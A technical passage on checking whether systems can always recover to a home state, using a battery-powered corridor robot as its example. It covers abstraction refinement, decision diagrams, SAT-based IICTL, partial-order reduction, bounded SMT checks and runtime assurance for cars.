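An "unknown" result can help choose which block to split. Shoham and Grumberg (2004), in *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL*, trace the uncertainty from an initial state to a block where it arises. Either the block mixes states that satisfy a basic proposition with states that do not, or one of its may-transitions matters to the answer but is not a must-transition. They then split the block to remove that cause. In the robot's case, (1, low) has a may-transition home that is not a must-transition, because a robot with an empty battery cannot use it. The split separates charge 0 from charges 1–4.

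After this split, the abstraction proves recovery from (1, 1–4), since the robot can reach the charger from every state in that block. An inward move from (2, 5–10) leads to (1, 1–4) or (1, 5–10), and the robot can reach the charger from both. Plain must-transitions cannot express this move because no single block contains all the results. Shoham and Grumberg therefore use *must hyper-transitions*, which lead from a block to a set of blocks. Such a transition exists if every state in the block can move into some member of the set. With these, the abstraction also proves recovery from (2, 5–10).

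Without hyper-transitions, splitting a block can make an abstraction less informative. If all non-zero charges at cell 1 were in one block, (2, high) would have an ordinary must-transition to that block, and the proof of recovery would succeed. Splitting the block into 1–4 and 5–10 removes the transition, so the proof fails. *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) describes refinement as removing may-transitions or turning them into must-transitions. Splitting blocks is sure to work this way only if the abstraction uses hyper-transitions. The number of hyper-transitions can grow exponentially with the number of blocks, although Shoham and Grumberg describe a construction that often avoids this.

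In the second round, the uncertain move is inward from (2, 1–4). It succeeds for charges 2–4 but strands a robot with charge 1 at (1, 0), so the tool separates charge 1. This proves recovery from (2, 2–4) and (3, 5–10), and rules out recovery with charge 1 from cell 2 or beyond. The table shows how many of the 121 concrete states each abstraction places in the two bounds.

| Battery blocks | Inner bound on the recoverable set | Outer bound on the recoverable set |
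|---|---|---|
| 0–4, 5–10 | 17 | 121 |
| 0, 1–4, 5–10 | 27 | 111 |
| 0, 1, 2–4, 5–10 | 36 | 102 |
| all eleven levels separate | 66 | 66 |

The two bounds close in on the true recoverable set, b ≥ x, from below and above. The free robot can reach (10, 0) in ten outward moves, and the outer bound excludes that state after the first split, which proves a "no". For the guarded robot, proving a "yes" takes eight splits in this order, because the may-transitions keep leading to states that the robot cannot actually reach.

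A better choice of blocks gives the same result in one step. In *predicate abstraction*, a block consists of all states that agree on a chosen list of true-or-false conditions, each of which may relate several variables. Here we split each cell into the states with b ≥ x, which have enough charge, and those with b < x. An inward move keeps b ≥ x true, so every state with enough charge has must-transitions all the way home. The guard on outward moves also keeps b ≥ x true, so no may-transition leads from enough charge to too little. This proves that the guarded robot is recoverable, using 21 abstract states. The free robot is not recoverable, because a run to (6, 4) ends in a block from which no sequence of may-transitions leads home.

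According to Godefroid, if an infinite system satisfies a branching-time formula, some finite abstraction proves it, provided that the abstraction can use hyper-transitions and can record that certain loops end. This does not contradict the undecidability results, because someone still has to find the abstraction and prove that it fits the system. The machine that counts up to any number n and then runs a program on n shows that no search can do both for every system.

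### When both bounds are too loose

*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* uses failed checks to decide which blocks to split. For safety properties, the tool finds an abstract run to a bad state and tries to replay it on the concrete system. If the replay fails, the tool splits the block where the abstract run stops matching any concrete run, then checks again.

For recoverability, a candidate counterexample is a block that lies in the outer bound on the reachable set but not in the inner bound on the recoverable set. The tool has to find out whether either bound is too imprecise. For example, the may-transitions of the guarded robot lead to (6, low), which it cannot actually reach, so the bound on the reachable set needs refining. The block (3, high) is reachable, but every state in it has a way home that the must-transitions of the low/high abstraction miss, so the bound on the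 recoverable set needs refining. The counterexample is real if the tool finds a concrete run to a state and an over-approximation shows that the state has no way home.

The same loop works on hybrid models, but the choice of split matters more there. The continuous robot's position x and charge b both fall at rate 1 on the way home. If we divide the plane of x and b into small boxes, a robot near the bottom edge of a box soon crosses into the box below. The abstraction therefore contains may-transitions straight down each column, as if the robot could drain its battery without getting closer to home. However small the boxes are, the outer bound on the reachable set includes lost states, so we cannot prove the robot recoverable with any grid of this kind.

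Splitting along the line b = x succeeds immediately, because b − x is constant on the inward journey and the turning rule stops it from falling below zero on the outward one. A tool for hybrid models therefore has to look for conditions that relate variables, not just cut each variable's range into smaller pieces. It also has to bound the effect of the differential equations numerically, with outer sets for may-transitions and inner sets for must-transitions. Since reachability is undecidable for general hybrid models, no splitting strategy can guarantee that the loop ends.

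### World models that allow too much

Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model of a guaranteed safe AI system cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification, and over-approximate them where feasible. This is sound for a specification that something must never happen, because adding behaviours to the model can only make such a specification harder to satisfy. If it holds in the larger model, it also holds in reality.

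The same advice can give a false "yes" when the property is "the system can still recover". Suppose someone in the corridor might pick up a stranded robot and carry it to the charger. A conservative model has to include this possibility. AG EF H then holds for the free robot, since even from (10, 0) some run leads home, but that run depends on help that nobody has promised. A model of an AI agent that manages files has the same problem if it allows for an administrator who might have kept a copy.

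A similar caution applies to one of the highest levels on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of world models, a model formally verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. "Sound" here means roughly that the abstract dynamics cover everything the detailed dynamics can do, so the model supplies only may-transitions. A verifier could use it to prove that a robot never leaves a building, but proving that the robot can always get back would also require must-transitions.

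They suggest that the model specify a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier check the specification separately for each combination, which avoids part of the difficulty. In one combination nobody ever helps, and there the free robot fails, as it should. The verifier must then let the "some run" in EF H range only over the robot's choices. This check can still be too generous, because the robot's way home may depend on knowing in advance what a person will do.

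### Fixing a recovery policy

Over-approximation is also sound for recoverability if we fix a *recovery policy*, a rule that chooses the system's actions in every state, and check that every run following it from a reachable state gets to H. If so, the system is recoverable, because each such run is itself a way home. The check covers all reachable states and all the policy's runs from them, rather than looking for just one run that gets home, so both sets can be over-approximated. If every run in the larger set reaches H, every real run does too.

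For the guarded robot, the policy can be "drive straight home". From any state with b ≥ x, the robot arrives within ten moves. The approach also works when the model is uncertain. Suppose a move may use one or two units of charge, and a new guard allows outward moves only when b ≥ 2x + 4. Every reachable state then satisfies b ≥ 2x, so the policy gets the robot home even if each move uses two units. Someone who isn't sure which parts of the corridor have carpet can allow both amounts everywhere without risking a false "yes". The policy check also gives the right answer in the model with people, where the free robot's policy fails from (6, 4) because in one outcome nobody comes.

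A run that gets stuck before it reaches H must count as a failure, but a careless abstraction can omit such runs. For example, with the free robot, the low/high blocks and the policy "move one cell inward", suppose that a robot with an empty battery has no next state. The only may-transition from (6, low) then leads to (5, low), the next one to (4, low), and eventually the robot reaches the charger. Every run in the abstraction ends in H, but only because the runs in which the battery runs out are missing. If a robot that cannot move instead stays where it is, the abstraction gains a run that remains in (6, low) forever, and the check correctly returns "unknown". A reviewer should therefore check that the policy's action is available in every state of a block, or that the model includes what happens when it is not.

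A poor policy can fail the check even when the system is recoverable. For example, a policy of waiting for a technician whenever the charge is below 5 leaves the guarded robot at (4, 4) for ever, although the robot could have driven home. A failed policy check therefore leaves recoverability unknown. If the system makes all its own choices, a working policy exists whenever the system is recoverable, because the policy can take the next move on a shortest way home from each state. The difficulty is finding a policy simple enough to write down and check. If wind makes some of the moves, there may be no working policy even though AG EF H holds.

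A tool can search for the policy. *Efficient CTL Verification via Horn Constraints Solving* (Beyene, Popeea and Rybalchenko, 2016) turns a formula such as AG EF H into a set of logical conditions. Some conditions require an outer bound, a set that contains all the reachable states. Others require that from each state in that set, some next move makes progress towards home according to a measure that cannot decrease for ever. The solver replaces each "some next move" with a specific choice, called a witness, and checks the resulting conditions, which contain only "for all". If the check fails, the solver uses the counterexample to rule out that choice and similar ones, then tries another.

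Beyene and colleagues give the example of a program with a counter that may start at zero or below. The property is that the program can always reach a state in which the counter is at least 1. An arbitrary input decides whether the program stays in or leaves the loop that increases the counter. If the input always makes the program leave at once, a counter at zero stays there. A suitable witness picks inputs that keep the program in the loop until the counter is positive. The witness is a policy for the input, so the proof is useful only if the operator controls the input. The user generally has to supply a template for the witnesses, and the search may not end. Even so, Beyene and colleagues report that their method outperformed specialised tools on examples from the PostgreSQL database server, the SoftUpdates patch system and the Windows kernel.

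## Large finite models: symbolic model checking

If a model has finitely many states, a program can in principle compute the recoverable set exactly, with no inner or outer bounds. Whether this works in practice depends mostly on how much memory the set takes up. The standard procedure for AG EF H has three steps:

1. Grow the recoverable set backwards. Start with X = H, add every state that has a move into X, and repeat until a round adds nothing.
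2. Take the complement of X. Its members are the *trap states*, the lost states from which no path leads home.
3. Search forwards from the initial states. If the search meets a trap state, the model is not recoverable. If it finishes without meeting one, the model is recoverable.

Tripakis's lecture slides *Formal Verification* (2019) treat the backward search as computing a *least fixpoint*. Write pre(X) for the set of states with a move into X, and let F(X) = H ∪ pre(X). Enlarging X never shrinks F(X), so the sets ∅, F(∅), F(F(∅)) and so on keep growing until one of them satisfies F(X) = X. With n states this takes at most n rounds, and the result is the smallest set that satisfies the equation. Starting from the empty set matters because, if every state has some move, as when the robot can always stand still, the set of all states also satisfies the equation. A program that started there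 and worked downwards would stop at once and report every such model as recoverable.

On the corridor robot's 121 states, the backward search begins with the 11 states at cell 0. The next round adds the 10 states at cell 1 with at least one unit of charge, and the round after adds the 9 at cell 2 with at least two. The set grows from 11 states to 21, 30, 38, 45, 51, 56, 60, 63, 65 and finally 66. The other 55 states, where b < x, are the trap states. For the free robot, the forward search finds the trap state (6, 4) in its sixth round, after visiting 13 states. For the guarded robot, it visits all 16 reachable states and finds no trap state.

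The last step can also run backwards, starting with the 66 recoverable states and repeatedly removing every state that has a move out of the set. This leaves all the starting states from which the system would be recoverable. For the guarded robot, all 66 remain. For the free robot, only (0, 0) remains after six rounds. In that state the robot is at the charger with an empty battery, and it counts as recoverable because it can never leave.

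The procedure can also show what recovery depends on, such as human intervention, which is one concern of the project *Design-Time Computation of the Recoverability of a System*. If one repeats the backward search without the moves that people make, any state that drops out of the recoverable set needs human help to recover.

### State explosion

Both searches take time proportional to the size of the graph. Krebs, Meier and Mundhenk (2015) recall in *The model checking fingerprints of CTL operators* that checking CTL formulas in general is P-complete, so it takes polynomial time but is probably hard to speed up with parallel processors. Checking AG EF H is easier because it only nests one graph reachability question inside another.

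The graph can become too large to store. Five independent corridor robots have 121⁵ states, about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, and ten have about 6.7 × 10²⁰. A table with one bit per state takes 3.2 gigabytes for five robots and 84 billion gigabytes for ten. Storing only the reachable states postpones the problem. Five guarded robots can reach 16⁵ = 1,048,576 states, but ten can reach about 1.1 trillion.

If the robots never affect one another, checking one of them is enough. Once they have to share a charger or keep out of each other's way, the check has to consider combinations of their states. A later section covers models whose parts interact only a little.

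### Decision diagrams

*Symbolic model checking* carries out the same steps on sets of states without listing their members. One robot's state fits into eight bits, four for x and four for b, so a set of states is a yes-or-no function of those bits. A *binary decision diagram* (BDD) represents this function as a flow chart. Each node tests one bit and has an arrow for each outcome. Every path tests the bits in the same order and ends at "in" or "out". To keep the chart small, a BDD stores identical parts only once and omits any test whose two outcomes lead to the same place.

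The chart for the robot's 66 recoverable states has 20 nodes if the order alternates between the bits of x and b, starting with the most significant. For five robots, we can chain five such charts together by replacing each chart's "in" exit with the start of the next. The chain has 100 nodes and represents 66⁵ states, about 1.25 billion. Ten robots need 200 nodes.

All the operations in the procedure work directly on the diagrams. Union and intersection take time at most proportional to the product of the two diagrams' sizes, and complement swaps the two exits. To compute pre(X), the program uses a diagram of the moves, which has one set of bits for the current state and another for the next. It intersects this diagram with X, read as a set of next states, and then eliminates the next-state bits, keeping every current state that has at least one move into X. For a fixed order of bits, each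 set has exactly one fully reduced diagram, so the program can tell whether a round has added anything by comparing two diagrams.

The order of the bits can determine whether a check succeeds. If the positions of all five robots come before any of their charges, the diagram for the same set grows from 100 nodes to more than 161,000. It needs a separate node for each of the 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations of positions, because each combination places different requirements on the charges. Keeping bits that constrain each other close together helps. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so tools use heuristics and reorder the bits while they run.

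Some sets need a large diagram in every variable order. Bryant, who introduced these diagrams in their current form, proved that the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers needs exponentially many nodes in every order. Diagrams usually stay small for models made of similar parts that each interact with a few neighbours. They tend to become very large when membership in a set depends on many values at once. The diagrams built partway through a search can also be much larger than the final one, so a program may run out of memory even when the final diagram would be small. Somenzi and Bradley report in *IC3* that BDDs for the reachable states, or for the states that can reach a target, are often prohibitively large.

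This problem can affect recoverable sets. If robots share a charger, whether they can all get home may depend on every robot's distance and charge and on the order in which they arrive. The diagram for the recoverable set can be huge even when the diagram for the moves is small.

The famous state counts date from the method's early years. Programs that listed states one by one handled up to several million. In 1990 Burch, Clarke and colleagues used BDDs to check a simple pipelined circuit with more than 10²⁰ states, and refinements soon raised the figure to 10¹²⁰ for similarly regular circuits. These records do not predict what a tool can do with another model. Ten corridor robots have more states than the 1990 circuit, and their recoverable set takes only 200 BDD nodes, but a model with far fewer states can be too hard for a tool if just one set is irregular or its variables are badly ordered.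 The engines that now dominate hardware checking avoid computing exact sets, so researchers usually report how many problems they solve within a time limit.

### Why the strongest hardware engines do not apply directly

These engines use SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a formula over true-or-false variables has a solution. IC3, a widely used algorithm of this kind, proves that no run reaches a bad state. *CIll* (2026), a paper on generating invariants with language models, describes how it works. IC3 maintains a list of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ, where Fᵢ contains every state the system can reach within i steps, and usually others. Suppose Fₖ contains a bad state s. IC3 uses the solver to check whether any other state in Fₖ₋₁ can move to s. If none can, it removes s, along with as many similar states as the solver can rule out at once. If some state can, IC3 tries to rule out that state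 one step earlier. IC3 stops when it finds a real run to a bad state or when two neighbouring sets become equal. In the second case, no move leaves the set, so it is an *invariant* that excludes the bad states.

IC3 therefore needs a formula for the bad states. For recoverability these are the trap states, and the model does not come with a formula for them. We also cannot restate the property in linear-time logic, which describes individual runs, for the reason given in the first section. We first have to compute the trap set, or at least bound it, and the bound has to be accurate wherever the system comes close to the trap. For the guarded robot, an inner bound that omits only (5, 5) gives "unknown".

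Hassan, Bradley and Somenzi (2012), in *Incremental, Inductive CTL Model Checking*, found a way to use IC3 without computing the trap set in advance. Their algorithm, IICTL, keeps an inner and an outer bound for each part of the formula and improves them only where a particular state requires it. They call AG EF H *resetability*, after the requirement that a circuit can always return to its reset state. On the free robot, a run of the algorithm could go as follows:

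1. IC3 looks for a path from (0, 10) to a state that is not yet known to be recoverable, and finds (1, 9).
2. IC3 looks for a path from (1, 9) to H, and finds the single inward move. IICTL generalises this path and records that every state at cell 1 with some charge is recoverable.
3. IICTL repeats the first search, which now has to go to cell 2 or beyond, and continues in the same way.
4. Eventually the search finds (6, 4), from which no path leads home. IC3 proves this with an invariant such as b < x, so IICTL excludes all 55 trap states at once and answers "no".

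For the guarded robot, the search in the first step eventually fails because no unclassified state is reachable. IICTL then answers "yes".

IICTL's novelty is how it generalises paths. A state is a list of bit values. To generalise a state on a path home, IICTL flips one bit and checks whether every undecided state that matches the altered list also has a move into the known recoverable set. If so, it can drop the bit from the list, which then describes twice as many states. This check has the form "for all, there exists", which a SAT solver cannot handle in a single query, so IICTL alternates between two simpler ones. It looks for an undecided state with a move to a state outside the known set, then checks whether the same state has another move into the set. If it does, IICTL adds that state and similar ones to the known set and continues. If it doesn't, IICTL can use IC3 to check whether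 the state is reachable, because an unreachable exception doesn't matter.

Hassan and colleagues tested IICTL on 363 properties of 33 models, with a limit of 300 seconds per property, and compared it with VIS, a checker based on BDDs.

| Method | Timeouts | Solved by this method only | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IICTL | 85 | 23 | 27,613 s |
| VIS, computing the reachable set first | 98 | 15 | 32,220 s |
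| VIS, without that step | 102 | 1 | 31,555 s |

The advantage is modest, and one model called "checkers" accounts for 46 of IICTL's 85 timeouts. The methods failed on different problems, so it makes sense to run both. IICTL also timed out on three safety properties that IC3 alone solved quickly, because IICTL got stuck in difficult searches that turned out to be unnecessary. Hassan and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary because no collection of branching-time properties from real designs existed, and they do not report the AG EF properties separately. In his thesis, *Incremental, Inductive Model Checking* (2014), Hassan calls IICTL the first practical SAT-based algorithm for branching-time properties.

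### What evidence to ask for

When a linear-time property fails, a tool can print one run that violates it. When AG EF H fails, the tool must give a run to a lost state t and a proof that no run from t reaches H.

*Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (Rensink, 2026) specifies exactly what such a proof must contain. A state in the evidence is *closed* if the evidence includes all its outgoing moves. A path home needs no closed states, because it remains a path home whatever other moves exist. To show that t has no way home, the evidence must include every state reachable from t, and all of them must be closed and outside H. If one were not closed, it might have a move to H that the evidence omits.

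For the free robot, this means the run from (0, 10) to (6, 4) and the 15 states reachable from (6, 4), all closed. A shorter refutation continues the run for four more moves to (10, 0), where the battery is empty. It has eleven states, and only the last has to be closed, because the robot can only stand still there. When a refutation is too long to read, having the tool continue the run deeper into the trap may therefore give a shorter one.

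In a large model, nobody can list all the closed states. A formula T can replace the list if t satisfies T, no state in H satisfies T, and no move leads from a state that satisfies T to one that does not. For the robot, T can be b < x. A solver can check the three conditions separately, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the program that found T. When IC3 shows that a state cannot reach H, the invariant it produces is such a formula.

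To support a "yes", a tool should provide a set that contains the initial states and that no move leaves, along with a way home from each state in the set. Rensink notes that a checker that lists states can produce this evidence without extra work. During the backward search, it records the move that caused it to add each state. If the search is breadth-first, these moves form the shortest ways home, so they also give a recovery policy. For models too large to list, a measure that decreases along the way home replaces the recorded moves (see the section on invariants).

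Existing tools may provide less than this. ASSET, the checker used in *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!*, prints a run, marks the point after which progress is impossible, and adds a loop that the system can then repeat forever. The loop shows one way the system can continue without making progress but does not prove that progress is impossible, so the user has to trust ASSET's search.

A positive result also needs scrutiny, because recovery may depend on another participant's actions. *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!* describes a model of Peterson's algorithm, which lets several customers take turns using a resource that only one may use at a time. The model contained an indexing error that could leave a customer waiting until another one arrived. ASSET still confirmed that a given customer could always get access eventually, because customers in the model had no way to stop making requests, so another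 could always arrive. Once each customer could stop for good, ASSET found the error in a two-customer model after 163 states.

### Reductions that preserve AG EF

If the robots are identical, a checker can use *symmetry reduction* to merge states that differ only in which robot is where. For five robots, this leaves 234,531,275 combinations instead of 2.6 × 10¹⁰, about 110 times fewer. The saving can't exceed a factor of 5! = 120, the number of ways to rename the robots. For ten robots, the limit is 10!, or about 3.6 million.

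Merging these states gives the exact answer, unlike the battery blocks in the previous section. Renaming the robots throughout a run home gives a run home from the renamed state, so either all the merged states are recoverable or none is. This requires H to treat the robots alike, as "all robots are home" does. If H is "robot 3 is home", the checker may merge only states that differ by a renaming of the other four robots.

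*Partial-order reduction* uses the fact that the order of independent moves often doesn't matter. If five robots each take one step, the full graph contains all 120 orders and the 32 states along them, although every order leads to the same result. In each state, the reduced search explores only some of the available moves, called a *stubborn set*, and postpones the rest. The basic conditions require that the postponed moves can neither disable the chosen ones nor lead to a different result if they come first.

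These conditions alone do not preserve AG EF H. Suppose a model contains the free robot and a lamp that blinks forever. The blinking never affects the robot, so the basic conditions allow the search to explore only the lamp's moves. The search then finds only two states, lamp on and lamp off, both with the robot at the charger, and wrongly concludes that the free robot is recoverable. Researchers call this the *ignoring problem*.

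Stronger conditions preserve every CTL formula without the "next" operator, including AG EF H. *A Detailed Account of The Inconsistent Labelling Problem of Stutter-Preserving Partial-Order Reduction* (2020) explains that the extra strength is needed to preserve the model's branching structure. The usual version of these conditions requires the search to explore either one move or all available moves in each state, which limits the saving.

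*Stop It, and Be Stubborn!* proves that the basic conditions are sufficient in one important case. If each named move has only one possible outcome, the basic method preserves whether a *terminal state*, one with no moves, is reachable from every reachable state. We can turn recoverability into this property by adding a move from every home state to a new state, "retired", in which everything stops. Every other state must have at least one move, so a stranded robot has to be able to stand still. A terminal state is then reachable from every reachable state exactly when H is. Retiring also stops the lamp, so the lamp's moves are no longer independent of everything else, and the search cannot ignore the robot. But the retiring move depends on the position of every robot, which leaves fewer independent moves to postpone.

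If a stranded robot has no moves, its state is also terminal, and the construction would count it as a successful end. A second theorem in *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!* covers this case. If every state can reach a terminal state, then every state can reach a chosen set of states exactly when that set contains every terminal state in the reduced graph. For the free robot, the reduced graph contains terminal states such as (10, 0), which are neither home nor retired, so the check correctly returns "no". ASSET tests the theorem's premise with a backward search from the terminal states of the reduced graph.

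## Recovery within k steps: unrolling the model into an SMT query

Decision diagrams and SAT-based engines need states made of finitely many bits. If a model has real-valued or unbounded variables, or if its recoverable set has no compact diagram, a checker can still test for recovery within a limited number of moves. A system is *k-step recoverable* from a set S of starting states if it can get home from every state in S in at most k moves. For a fixed k, this condition can be written as a single finite formula that an SMT solver can work on.

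### The formula

Let T(s, a, s′) mean that action a can take the system from state s to state s′, and let H(s) mean that s is a home state. The condition is then

∀s₀ ∈ S ∃a₁, s₁, …, aₖ, sₖ: T(s₀, a₁, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, aₖ, sₖ) ∧ (H(s₀) ∨ … ∨ H(sₖ)).

Engineers call this *unrolling* the model, because the formula contains one copy of T for each step. The formula includes all k moves even if the system gets home earlier, so every state must have at least one move. The corridor robot satisfies this because it can always stand still.

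Ordinary bounded model checking, a standard way to look for bugs, also unrolls the model. It looks for a run of n steps from an initial state into a bad state:

∃s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₙ, sₙ: I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, a₁, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₙ₋₁, aₙ, sₙ) ∧ bad(sₙ).

The query for a bug within n steps uses only "there exists" quantifiers, so one set of values is enough to show that a bug exists. The recovery formula must hold for every starting state, and each state may need a different plan. Negating the formula doesn't help, because the solver would then have to find a starting state from which *all* plans fail. For models described by finitely many bits, finding a bug within n steps is NP-complete, while checking k-step recovery is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the for-all-there-exists class from the first section.

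### What a "yes" and a "no" prove

A "yes" for k implies that the system can recover from S when the number of steps is unlimited. A "no" shows only that k steps are not enough. For the guarded robot, with its 16 reachable states as S, the check succeeds for k = 5 and fails for k = 4 at (5, 5), which is five moves from the charger. For the free robot, the check fails at (6, 4) for every k.

These examples assume that S contains all the reachable states. In a large model nobody has that set, and a common substitute is the set of states reachable within n moves, which adds a second bound. If k is too small, a recoverable system fails the check, whereas if n is too small, an unrecoverable system can pass, because the check doesn't cover states that take more than n moves to reach.

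| Robot | Starting states found within | Recovery moves allowed | Result | Is the robot recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | n = 5 | k = 4 | "no", at (5, 5) | yes |
| Guarded | n = 5 | k = 5 | "yes" | yes |
| Free | n = 5 | k = 5 | "yes" | no |
| Free | n = 6 | any k | "no", at (6, 4) | no |

The bounds n and k both give inner sets, so together they can neither prove nor disprove recoverability. A claim to have "checked recovery to depth 20" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether 20 was n or k, and the value of the other.

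We can fix this by choosing an invariant as S. An invariant contains every reachable state, so a "yes" for any k then proves recoverability. S is an invariant if it contains every initial state and no move leads out of it. We can check each condition by searching for a counterexample with a query that uses only "there exists".

The k needed depends on the choice of invariant. The condition b ≥ x is an invariant of the guarded robot, but with this S the check fails for k = 5 at (6, 6), a state the robot never reaches. It succeeds only from k = 10. The condition x + b ≤ 10 is also an invariant, because outward moves leave x + b unchanged, inward moves lower it, and the charger sets it to 10. Requiring both conditions leaves 36 states, none beyond cell 5, and the check then succeeds for k = 5. The next section covers how to find such conditions.

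### Solving the query

For a finite model, the formula becomes a *quantified Boolean formula*, in which each true-or-false variable is marked "for all" or "there exists". With k = 5, the corridor robot needs 8 "for all" bits for its starting state and 50 "there exists" bits for its five actions and five later states. A solver could remove the "for all" variables by copying the rest of the formula once for each starting state, which takes 16 copies for one guarded robot and 1,048,576 for five. Dedicated solvers avoid most of this copying, but they can generally handle only much smaller formulas than SAT solvers can.

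Another method assumes that each action has a single outcome and splits the work between two solvers, neither of which has to handle alternating quantifiers.

1. One solver looks for a state in S from which none of the plans recorded so far leads home. At the start there are no plans, so any state in S will do.
2. The other solver looks for a plan of at most k moves from that state. If there is none, the answer is "no", and the state is the counterexample.
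3. If there is a plan, the checker records it and returns to step 1. Once the actions are fixed, "this plan works" is a condition on the starting state alone, so the first solver can exclude every state that satisfies it.
4. When the first solver finds no state, the answer is "yes".

For the guarded robot with k = 5, the first solver might find (5, 5) and the second the plan "inward five times". If we count a plan as successful as soon as the robot reaches the charger, this one works from every state with x ≤ 5 and b ≥ x, so the loop ends after one round. A plan such as "inward once, then stand still" covers only cell 1. The robot has three actions, so there are at most 3⁵ = 243 plans of five moves. Each round adds a new plan, so the loop takes at most 243 rounds.

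If actions are real numbers, the loop may never end. Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026), in *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, illustrate the difficulty with the formula "for every x between −1 and 1 there is a y between −1 and 1 with x + y = 0". The formula is true because y can be −x, but each recorded value of y works for only one x, so the loop would keep excluding single points. If x + y only has to lie within 0.25 of zero, four values of y (±0.25 and ±0.75) cover every x. As with undecidability, some slack in the requirement makes the problem much easier.

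When all the conditions are linear, a program can remove the "there exists" exactly. In the continuous version of the corridor, an inbound robot at (x, b) gets home if there is a driving time d ≥ 0 with x − d = 0 and b − d ≥ 0. The equation gives d = x, which leaves the condition b ≥ x. This procedure, called *quantifier elimination*, also works for polynomials, but Goubault and colleagues judge it too computationally demanding for most control problems, and it doesn't apply directly to differential equations in general. The solver dReal, which gives δ-decisions, accepts differential equations but allows at most one alternation, "there exists" before "for all", which is enough for the negated recovery formula.

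Goubault and colleagues instead divide the space of starting states into boxes. For each box, the program runs two tests, one to prove that every state in it satisfies the formula and one to prove that none does. If both fail, the program halves the box, down to a minimum width. This gives an inner and an outer bound on the set of recoverable states, separated by a layer of undecided boxes.

The tests use bounds on how strongly each variable affects the outcome. For example, if we ignore the battery, a robot that starts at x and drives for time d ends at x − d. Consider the box 2 ≤ x ≤ 2.5 with d from 0 to 5. The range of positions the robot can reach from every x in the box is wider when d varies more, because the robot chooses d, and narrower when x varies more, because it does not choose x. Here this range runs from −2.5 to 2. It contains 0, so every position in the box has a suitable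 driving time. With several variables and curved motion, the bounds are looser and the program needs more boxes.

A cruder test replaces each "there exists" variable with one fixed value, such as the midpoint of a small interval. This leaves a formula with only "for all" variables, which the program can split into pieces without losing precision. Goubault and colleagues prove that the test is sound, but it may miss solutions. For example, no single y satisfies x + y = 0 for two different values of x.

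A recovery policy gives an action for each state, not just for each box. With the policy's actions filled in, the negated k-step condition is that there exists a starting state, and perhaps a series of unlucky outcomes, from which the policy has not reached H after k moves. Because this condition has only existential quantifiers, an ordinary SMT query can check it.

A checker must put only the system's own choices under "there exists", whichever method it uses. One of Goubault and colleagues' examples is a car that moves at speed 1 and drifts by up to 0.01 per second. They prove that from any starting position x between 0.05 and 0.1, it can reach an x between 0.49 and 1 within half a second. Their formula also puts the initial heading under "there exists", which is reasonable when planning a launch. A car that needs to recover already has a heading, so a recovery check must put it under "for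 all".

### Choosing k

Sometimes the application determines k, for example when a backup battery lasts ten minutes. Otherwise a checker can start with a small k and use the states where it fails to choose the next value. If k = 4 fails at (5, 5), the checker can search for a longer plan from that state alone, which takes a query with only "there exists". The plan it finds has five moves, so the next value to try is k = 5. Searches from (6, 4) find no plan, which suggests that the state is unrecoverable but doesn't prove it.

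In a finite model, a "no" for a large enough k proves that there is no way home of any length. A shortest way home never visits the same state twice, so k never has to exceed the number of states outside H, which is 110 for the corridor. A much better limit is the first k for which no state needs exactly k + 1 moves. No state can then need more than k moves, since its shortest way home would pass through a state that needs exactly k + 1. For the corridor this limit is 10, the number of rounds in which the backward search added something. A "no" at (6, 4) with k = 10 therefore proves that the robot can never get home from there. Checking that no state needs exactly k + 1 moves also involves a quantifier alternation.

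An infinite model can be recoverable even though no single k is enough for every state. For example, suppose a counter can rise without limit but falls by one per move, and H contains only 0. Every state can reach H, but state n needs n moves. The compactness argument of Abou El Wafa and Platzer shows that some k is enough for a recoverable system if the starting set is closed and bounded and strict inequalities define both H and the tests.

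The k needed also depends on what counts as a step. If the continuous robot can drive for any length of time in one step, k = 2 is enough, because the robot turns round and then drives home. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the same journey takes dozens of steps. Allowing steps of any length keeps the formula short, but the solver then has to treat each step's duration as an unknown.

### Half-second recovery of a car

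Nigam and Talcott applied the fixed-policy method to cars in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*. Each car has an unverified main controller, which may use machine learning, and a simpler safe controller. Every 0.1 seconds, a monitor rates the situation as safer, safe, unsafe or bad. When the rating drops from safer to safe, the safe controller takes over. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the rating depends on how much distance would remain after an emergency stop, measured in seconds of driving at the current speed. In the basic version, at least three seconds is "safer", two to three is "safe", one to two is "unsafe", and less than one is "bad".

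They define recoverability over a period of t monitor ticks. On every run that starts at "safe" or better, the car must never be in a bad situation, and t ticks after any moment at level "safe", it must be at "safer" or better. The definition covers all runs under one fixed controller, so a different controller might succeed where this one fails.

The runs in this definition can be endless, but Nigam and Talcott prove that it is enough to check runs of t ticks that start at level "safe". Their theorem requires a sampling interval at which the monitor misses no bad situation between two samples and the car cannot drop from above "safe" to below it in a single tick. Any deterioration then shows up as "safe" in some sample, the check guarantees a return to "safer" t ticks later, and the same reasoning applies to the next deterioration. The check starts from every situation at level "safe", whether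 or not the car can reach it, so there is no bound n that could be too small.

Only the "never bad" part needs the first condition, because sampling that misses a bad situation could produce a false "yes". If sampling misses a moment when the car was already back at "safer", the worst outcome is a false "no". Nigam and Talcott give three versions of the first condition. The strictest alternates several times between "for all" and "there exists", and they considered it too hard to prove automatically, so they tested the two weaker ones.

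Nigam and Talcott's tool searches for counterexamples. Maude, a program that applies rewriting rules, generates the possible runs with symbols in place of speeds and positions, and the SMT solver Z3 checks whether any numbers satisfy the constraints on those symbols. The search covers all runs of the given length, so if it finds no counterexample, the property holds for every speed and distance in the scenario. Nigam and Talcott stopped each experiment after one hour.

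| Scenario | t | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, levels based on distance only | 5 | no | 115 s |
| Crossing, very slow or distant cars also count as "safer" | 4 | no | 27 s |
| The same | 5 | yes | 621 s |
| The same, with sensor errors of up to 33% or 50% | 5 | no | 103 s, 104 s |
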